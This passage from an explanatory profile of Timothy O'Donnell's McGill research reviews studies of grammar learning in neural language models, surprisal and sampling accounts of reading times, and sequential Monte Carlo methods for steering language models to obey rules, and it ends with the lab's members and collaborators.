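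That verdict goes further than the evidence. The slides list GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples of such models, but the experiment tested none larger than GPT-2-large. A string also counted as bad if GPT-2 assigned it a low probability, regardless of whether an English speaker would accept it. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that real languages are probably more structured than their artificial one. They suspect that the extra structure would make the task harder, since the models did worse when the target language concentrated its probability on fewer sentences.

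A later study examined what makes a language hard for such networks to learn. Chomsky and two co-authors had argued in *The New York Times* in 2023 that the biases of neural models differ fundamentally from those of people. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025), Someya, Svete, O'Donnell and colleagues tested neural models for one bias that people are thought to have. Human memory is limited, and languages tend to keep words that predict each other close together. The team measured this with *m*-local entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word given only the previous *m* − 1 words.

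They rearranged about 200,000 newspaper sentences to make 124 versions of the text, including the original. Every rearrangement was reversible, so it changed where the information was but not how much there was. Reversing each sentence barely raised the 4-local entropy, from 2.92 to 2.98, while shuffling the words across each whole sentence raised it to 4.60. The researchers then trained a small LSTM and a four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, on each version. The 4-local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well either network predicted new text. Tests on 225 randomly generated artificial languages gave similar results.

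So these networks share at least one preference with people, which counts against the broadest form of Chomsky's claim but not against the narrower claim that people, unlike networks, are biased toward hierarchical structure. The authors describe their evidence as correlational and don't explain how local uncertainty slows learning.

### Familiar patterns with new parts

Anyone who knows English can tell that "all blickets wug" contradicts "some blickets don't wug" without knowing what a blicket is, because "all", "some" and "don't" contribute the same meaning whatever nouns and verbs surround them. In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020), Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell tested whether neural networks learn to generalize systematically in this way.

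They trained four networks, none of them a transformer, to classify the logical relation between two sentences of a simple artificial language. The networks scored between 93% and 96% on new combinations of familiar words. The researchers then replaced the nouns and verbs with words that were not in the training data. The hardest cases were pairs like the blicket example, in which one sentence is true exactly when the other is false. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 24% to 91% across the networks after training on about 52,000 pairs, and from 74% to 86% after training on about 479,000.

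Another test reversed the order of the two sentences in pairs that a network had already classified correctly. If one sentence negates another, the second also negates the first. On the reversed pairs, the networks trained on the smaller set were right only 57% to 67% of the time, and results varied widely depending on which invented words were used. High scores on ordinary test data had hidden this weakness. Training on more data improved the results, but it is unclear whether even more data would have fixed the problem.

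By 2020, models such as BART and T5 were trained on large amounts of ordinary text before being trained for a specific task. In *Systematic Generalization by Finetuning?*, Chakraborty, Cheung and O'Donnell (2023) trained these two models further on transformations that move whole phrases, as when a speaker turns a statement into a question. The models could perform a transformation on the type of sentence used in this training, but did much worse on other types. They often seemed to use shortcuts, such as copying the first word of the sentence.

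Other research on the same two models has had mixed results. To turn "the dog that is barking was hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move "was", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) tested question formation and passive sentences, and concluded that BART and T5, unlike networks trained from scratch, have a bias toward such hierarchical rules because of their earlier training on text. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022), a small add-on network trained on suitable examples could recover the meanings of three difficult sentence types from BART's internal encodings with 82% to 92% accuracy, compared with 0% to 27% when it was trained on the benchmark's original examples. This suggests that BART encoded the information, but the part of the system that produced the answer did not learn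 to use it for new structures.

### Do words that predict each other belong together?

In "several ravens flew out of their nests", grammar links "ravens" to "flew", and each word also makes the other more likely. If the two kinds of link usually coincided, a learner might recover much of a language's grammar from prediction alone. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, tested this with BERT and similar models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. For each pair of words in a sentence they calculated

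log [P(word 1 | the rest of the sentence) / P(word 1 | the rest without word 2)],

which is large when word 2 helps a great deal in predicting word 1. They then linked up each sentence in the way that gave the highest total, and compared the links with those that linguists had marked by hand in 1,700 sentences from *The Wall Street Journal*.

| Method | Share of links that match |
|---|---|
| Random links | 0.22 |
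| Word2Vec, which ignores the sentence context | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT, the best of the language models | 0.48 |
| Joining each word to its neighbour | 0.49 |

The best model did no better than joining neighbouring words. The result was similar in other languages and when the team used parts of speech instead of words. Networks designed to favour grammatical structure scored 0.44 and 0.45, compared with 0.44 for a plain LSTM.

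Hoover and colleagues stress that these scores do not measure the quality of a language model. A model can predict text very well while relying on associations that have little to do with grammar, and it may hold grammatical information that this method does not extract. Another team reported similar numbers around the same time and was more hopeful about recovering grammar this way. The result suggests that a learner who tracks only which words predict each other would need some further bias to arrive at the links linguists draw.

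### Linguistics puzzles for larger models

Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are contests for school students, resemble the textbook problems that Ellis and colleagues used. They give a few sentences in a little-known language with translations, and the solver has to translate new ones. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on 629 such problems in 41 languages. The models did worse the more a puzzle depended on the internal structure of words, and better when the language resembled English. No model solved more than one question in a puzzle on Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language whose verbs carry many affixes. All ten completed a puzzle on Engenni, a Niger-Congo language, that involved no word structure.

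Marking the boundaries between stems and affixes raised the scores of the better models. Their errors therefore came partly from tokenization, which often splits unfamiliar words in the wrong places, and not only from weak reasoning. The strongest models in the study were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

### O'Donnell's stated views

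In the February 2023 talk, O'Donnell called neural language models the most important class of AI models at the time. He was more critical of image generators, which he judged not "(sufficiently)" compositional, even at very large sizes. As an example, he showed the request "An apple on top of a box to the left of a can", which he had given to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, two systems from 2022. The slides include no success rate over many requests, so the example illustrates his claim without showing how often the systems fail.

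He contrasted them with an early prototype that translates a sentence into logical constraints on a scene and then generates scenes that satisfy those constraints. Its pictures never put objects in the wrong relation, but O'Donnell said it had "far less flexibility and coverage than neural models". The prototype itself uses neural networks to help with inference, and he did not propose abandoning them. The paper on sound rules recommends a similar combination, with symbolic rules for exact patterns and neural networks for looser ones.

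O'Donnell appears to have made no public statement on AI safety, alignment or governance.

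## Sampling in human reading and in text generation, and the McGill group

Bayesian inference looks less practical for incremental processing than for the other two properties of language that O'Donnell set out to explain. A reader takes in several words a second and should, in principle, reweigh every possible interpretation of the sentence at each word. The reader could instead guess, drawing an interpretation at random, with more likely ones drawn more often, and keeping it if it fits the next word. O'Donnell and his colleagues have tested this idea against human reading times, and they use a more elaborate version of it to make the output of language models follow rules.

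### Surprisal and the guessing reader

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If "toast" has a probability of 1/2 after "she buttered the", its surprisal is 1 bit. If "trombone" has a probability of one in a million, its surprisal is about 20 bits. People take longer to read words with higher surprisal, and most researchers have assumed that the relation is a straight line:

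reading time = α + β × surprisal.

John Hale suggested this link in 2001. Roger Levy later showed that surprisal equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a reader's beliefs before and after the word, so it measures how much the word changes those beliefs. Neither argument describes a procedure that would run more slowly at surprising words.

In *The Plausibility of Sampling as an Algorithmic Theory of Sentence Processing* (2023), Hoover, Sonderegger and colleagues, with O'Donnell as senior author, looked for an algorithm whose work depends on how likely each word is. Most familiar algorithms don't meet this requirement. Many parsers list every analysis that a grammar allows, so their work depends on the size of the grammar instead. A neural language model does the same amount of arithmetic however likely the next word is.

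Guessing does qualify. Suppose a reader keeps drawing interpretations until one fits the next word. If the word has probability *p*, each draw succeeds with probability *p*, so the number of draws has

average = 1/*p* and variance = (1 − *p*)/*p*².

| Probability of the word | Surprisal in bits | Average guesses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 10 | 9.5 |
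| 1/100 | 6.6 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 999.5 |

Every extra bit of surprisal doubles the average number of guesses, whereas on the linear account it adds a fixed number of milliseconds. The number of guesses also becomes more variable, because a reader may find a rare interpretation on the first try or the three-thousandth. A reader who never repeats a failed guess needs fewer guesses, but when Hoover and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 items, a few common and most rare, the number still rose faster than linearly with surprisal.

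The hypothesis therefore predicts that reading time rises more and more steeply as surprisal increases, and that it varies more for surprising words. Nearly all earlier studies had assumed a constant variance.

### What the reading times show

To test this, the team used the Natural Stories corpus, ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Its makers edited the stories to include many rare constructions, which helps because a straight line and a curve differ most at high surprisal. They had 181 native speakers read the stories one word at a time, pressing a button to reveal the next word. Hoover and colleagues estimated each word's surprisal with eleven language models. The simplest was a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four before it, and the largest was a version of GPT-3. In their statistical analysis, they let the curve take any smooth shape, accounted for differences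 between readers, and let the variance change with surprisal.

Both the average and the variance of reading time rose with surprisal for all eleven language models. The relationship between average reading time and surprisal was roughly linear with the 5-gram model but curved upward with the more accurate models, most of all with the largest GPT-3. Removing the most surprising words reduced the curve but did not eliminate it.

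The curve bends far less than the table above would suggest. Researchers commonly discard reading times under 100 or over 3,000 milliseconds from this dataset, so the remaining times differ by at most a factor of 30. Pure guessing would take 500 times as many guesses for a word with probability 1/1,000 as for one with probability 1/2. The result supports the predicted direction but doesn't confirm the formula 1/*p*.

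The finding on variance helps to rule out the rival explanation that readers check interpretations in a fixed order, starting with the most likely. Such readers would also slow down more and more steeply, but they would take the same time on every reading. The finding is weaker evidence for guessing in particular, since many processes that take longer on average also vary more.

In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion from more data. They analysed over 2.2 million observations from six English datasets, three of them recordings of eye movements. They fitted several curves to part of each dataset and compared how well the curves predicted the rest. Overall, plain surprisal predicted reading times better than surprisal raised to the power 4/3 or 2, which would bend the graph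 upward, or to the power 1/2 or 3/4, which would flatten it. However, they found a slight upward bend in the Natural Stories data that Hoover and colleagues had used, and also across all six datasets when they took surprisal from GPT-J or GPT-3, the two largest models they tried.

Much of the dispute is about which language model best approximates a human reader's expectations. Hoover and colleagues argue that weak models hide a real bend in the graph of reading time against surprisal. If a story has been about a lighthouse for three pages, a reader expects the word "lighthouse", but a model given only the current sentence may assign it a low probability. The word then has a short reading time and a high estimated surprisal, which pulls down the right-hand end of the graph. Shain and colleagues suspect the opposite, that strong models create a false bend. The stories are available online,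 so GPT-3 may have trained on them and may underestimate how surprising their oddest words are to a person. That would compress the right-hand end of the graph and make a straight line look curved.

The second explanation currently has more support. The smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which is over 1,000 times its size. Hoover and colleagues had suggested that stronger models might look worse only because researchers assumed a straight-line relationship between surprisal and reading time, but GPT-2 still did better than GPT-3 when the curve could take any shape. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) also supports the second explanation. It tracks the Pythia models through their training and finds that their surprisal generally matched reading times best at the stage when it was most similar to surprisal calculated from counts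 of short word sequences.

Evidence from other languages also mostly points to a linear relationship. Shain and colleagues cite a study of ten languages other than English that found little sign of a curve. *A systematic evaluation of Dutch large language models’ surprisal estimates* reports a linear relationship in two datasets. In a third, the shape depended on the language model, curving upward for a small Dutch GPT-2 and mostly downward for a multilingual model.

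In general, a straight line thus better describes how average reading time increases with surprisal, which counts against the simplest guessing procedures. However, the linear account is incomplete, because Hoover and colleagues knew of no algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to surprisal. The comparisons by Shain and colleagues also focused on average reading time, so they do not refute the finding on variance.

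In a McGill dissertation, *The Cost of Information*, Hoover (2024) looks beyond predictability to explain what makes a word hard to process, and proposes that the effort depends on how much the word changes the reader's beliefs. This change can differ from surprisal. A misprint, for example, is very improbable but need not change what the reader thinks the sentence means.

An earlier model of reading, by Levy and others, connects this work to O'Donnell's research on language models. It keeps a fixed number of partial interpretations, called particles, extends each at every word, and favours those that fit. The model therefore does the same amount of work at every word, and difficulty appears only as a higher chance that no particle fits. Hoover and colleagues note that a version that kept drawing particles until enough fitted would again slow down at surprising words.

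### Making a language model obey a rule

The method behind Levy's model is sequential Monte Carlo, and O'Donnell's group has used it since 2025 to control what language models write. A programmer may need a database query that runs, or a sentence that uses only certain words. In reading, the guess has to fit the next word. Here the text has to fit the rule, and the aim is to sample from

P(text | text obeys the rule) = P(text) / P(rule),

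where P(text) is the language model's probability for a text that obeys the rule and P(rule) is the total probability of all such texts. Texts that break the rule get zero.

The simplest correct method is the one the guessing reader uses. The program generates whole texts and discards them until one obeys the rule, which takes 1/P(rule) attempts on average. This is too slow when the rule is strict, so most systems instead block forbidden tokens one at a time as the model writes. Every text then obeys the rule, but some texts appear too often and others too rarely.

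To see why, suppose a model can begin in two ways, neither of which breaks the rule. It gives opening A the higher probability, but A almost never leads to a valid ending.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a valid ending | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Product of the two | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Correct share of valid texts | 9% | 91% |
| Share when the system blocks tokens | 90% | 10% |

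The system has nothing to block at the first step, so it picks A 90% of the time. It then forces the text into one of A's rare valid endings, however unnatural, and never goes back to check whether A was a good start.

Sequential Monte Carlo repairs this by writing many texts at once. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the three steps, which the program repeats as the texts grow:

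1. Extend each partial text by one token.
2. Multiply its weight by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the language model's probability for that token and *q* is the probability with which the program actually chose it.
3. If a few texts have come to hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. Good texts get copied and bad ones disappear.

Of 1,000 partial texts, about 900 start with A and 100 with B. Suppose the next token determines whether a text can end validly, and the program blocks tokens that would prevent a valid ending. Blocking raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens above those the model assigned, and *p*/*q* corrects for this. The ratio is 0.01 for the A texts and 0.9 for the B texts. The A texts have a total weight of 900 × 0.01 = 9 and the B texts 100 × 0.9 = 90, so about 9% of the new set starts with A, which is the correct share.

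The method is exact only with infinitely many texts. With ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none starts with B, and reweighting can't add an opening that the program never tried. Problems that show up late are also harder to repair, because the program may have discarded the better openings by then.

### Results on code, queries and grammar

*Syntactic and semantic control of large language models via sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, describes a general system of this kind. O'Donnell was again the senior author. The rules can concern form, such as balanced brackets, or meaning, such as a requirement that a query name only columns the database has. The team tested the system on Python code for data science, translation of questions into database queries, inference of goals, and molecule design. Small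 open models steered in this way outperformed models more than eight times their size, as well as closed models fine-tuned for the task. The team also compared versions of the system and found that the gains came from a closer approximation to the correct distribution. This comparison was important because a small model might also have improved just because the system filtered out its errors.

Blocking is also slow, because a model may choose from more than 100,000 tokens and each must be tested against a complicated rule at every step. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) return to guessing. Their program draws a token, tests only that one, and draws again if the rule forbids it. If the permitted tokens hold 95% of the probability, the first draw nearly always succeeds. The method typically needs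 orders of magnitude fewer tests than blocking, and it saves more with better models because their first choices obey the rule more often. With little extra computation, the program also produces unbiased estimates of the weights that sequential Monte Carlo needs. On five kinds of task, including generating database queries, molecules and JSON (a common data format), it beat the best existing methods in speed and quality. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at COLM, a conference on language models held in Montréal that year.

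O'Donnell co-authored two papers from 2026 that extend the approach. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) applies it to English teaching, where a tutor might want to use "enjoy" followed by a verb in *-ing*. Each grammar rule is a short program with two parts. In this example, a quick check during generation rewards partial sentences that contain "enjoy", and a full grammatical analysis at the end confirms that an *-ing* verb depends on it.

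On five such constructions, Qwen 2 0.5B, a very small model, used the right grammar 58% of the time with one particle and 98% with eight. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. When the team also limited the small model to about 3,400 elementary words, it still reached 94% with eight particles. In a harder test with up to six constructions in one reply, the larger Llama 3.1 8B averaged 78% with 32 particles, compared with 69% for the best earlier method.

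The team then had GPT-5.4 write checking programs for all 1,222 skills in a catalogue of English grammar, and four of these were unusable. Llama 3.1 8B, steered by the rest, produced the target 89% of the time at the lowest level of difficulty and 75% at the highest. GPT-5.4, simply told what to write, did so about 95% of the time at both levels. Steering therefore makes a small model usable on a phone or laptop, though it still hits the target less often than a frontier model. Steering is also slow. With 32 particles, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 60 words a minute, which is slower than learners read. The team did not test whether anyone learns more English this way.

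Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the method to combine several models or prompts. In a small demonstration, they gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for endings that were likely under both. Multiplying the two probabilities token by token favoured bland endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word in both cases. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan". The whole-ending scores correlated at 0.96 with those from a prompt that asked outright for a physicist and author, against 0.09 for the token-by-token scores. Token-by-token multiplication causes the same distortion here as in the example of openings A and B, even though there is no rule to obey. On larger text-generation tasks, multiplying probabilities worked better than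 the usual practice of averaging them.

### From tokens to characters

Chan and colleagues could combine models with different tokens because they first converted them all to bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. This builds on *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, another 2025 paper, by Tim Vieira, O'Donnell and colleagues. A stray space at the end of a prompt can change a model's answer because it changes how the text divides into tokens. To avoid this, Vieira and colleagues calculate the probability of the characters themselves by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell them. There can be very many of these sequences, so the paper gives both an exact algorithm and a faster approximate one. The approximation was accurate at reasonable speed on four public models.

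The mismatch also affects reading research. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", while a standard linguistic scheme splits it into "do" and "n't". In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should first decide which units matter for their question and then convert the language model to them. In *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) later replaced an approximation in that kind of conversion with random sampling and repeated a published analysis of reading times. The estimated surprisal of the whole text fell by 106 nats (about 153 bits), but the conclusions stayed the same. O'Donnell did not write either paper, but two of his regular co-authors, Vieira and Ryan Cotterell, co-wrote both.

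### The laboratory and its partners

O'Donnell directs the Montréal Computational and Quantitative Linguistics Laboratory with two McGill colleagues, Morgan Sonderegger and Siva Reddy. Sonderegger co-wrote the 2023 reading study, which began as one of Hoover's doctoral evaluation papers, according to McLing's *Hoover et al. in Open Mind*.

Hoover, who now publishes as Jacob Hoover Vigly, also led the study of whether words that predict each other belong together. By 2025 Hoover Vigly was at MIT, where Clark, Vigly and colleagues studied how people mentally correct errors in what they read or hear (*Resource-Rational Noisy-Channel Language Processing*, 2025). The two 2026 papers on sequential Monte Carlo give Hoover Vigly's affiliation as CHI-FRO, a research organization that O'Donnell lists alongside McGill and Mila.

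Benjamin LeBrun, who led the study of rare sentences and nonsense, wrote a master's thesis on connecting language to the world through probabilistic programs. LeBrun then worked at CHI-FRO as lead software engineer for GenLM, the toolkit that McCurdy and colleagues used to write their grammar rules. LeBrun is now a research engineering lead at an unannounced startup. Emily Goodwin, who led the "blicket" experiments as a master's student, went on to a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford, according to McGill NLP's *People*.

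In doctoral work at McGill, Michaela Socolof returned to the question of what speakers store. In a 2022 paper, Socolof, O'Donnell and others measured two features of idioms such as "spill the beans": how unusual the words' meanings are, and how far those meanings depend on the words appearing together. Idioms scored high on both, but the two were unrelated across phrases in general. They took this as a sign that idioms may not need special mental machinery.

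Eva Portelance worked with O'Donnell and Reddy as a postdoctoral researcher from 2023 and is now an assistant professor at HEC Montréal. Their joint project concerned two theories of how children start learning language. One holds that children use the meanings of words to work out grammar, and the other that they use grammar to work out meanings, as when "the cat is gorping the dog" suggests that gorping is something one animal does to another. The researchers trained neural networks on sentences paired with images and found both effects. Networks that learned grammar and meaning at the same time showed the strongest effects, learned better grammars and interpreted new verbs better. Portelance and colleagues conclude that the two theories describe parts of a single process, in which each kind of knowledge narrows the possibilities for the other. The results show that a learner could benefit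 in this way, but they don't establish that children do.

McGill NLP still lists Amanda Doucette as O'Donnell's doctoral student, working on computational phonology. Its list includes students who started in January 2026, but it also shows Hoover and LeBrun as current students, so it is not fully up to date. Mila lists six doctoral students, one master's student and one collaborating researcher under O'Donnell, though two of the doctoral students have someone else as principal supervisor.

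Much of the recent work on language models involves collaborators outside McGill. Those at MIT include Vikash Mansinghka, who works on probabilistic programming, and Joshua Tenenbaum, a member of O'Donnell's dissertation committee. Ben Lipkin, the prize-winning paper's first author, finished a doctorate there in December 2025. Cotterell and Vieira are at ETH Zürich, as is Karolina Stańczak, who was a postdoc with Reddy at McGill. Alexander Lew, whose 2023 software was the starting point for Loula and colleagues' system, is now at Yale.
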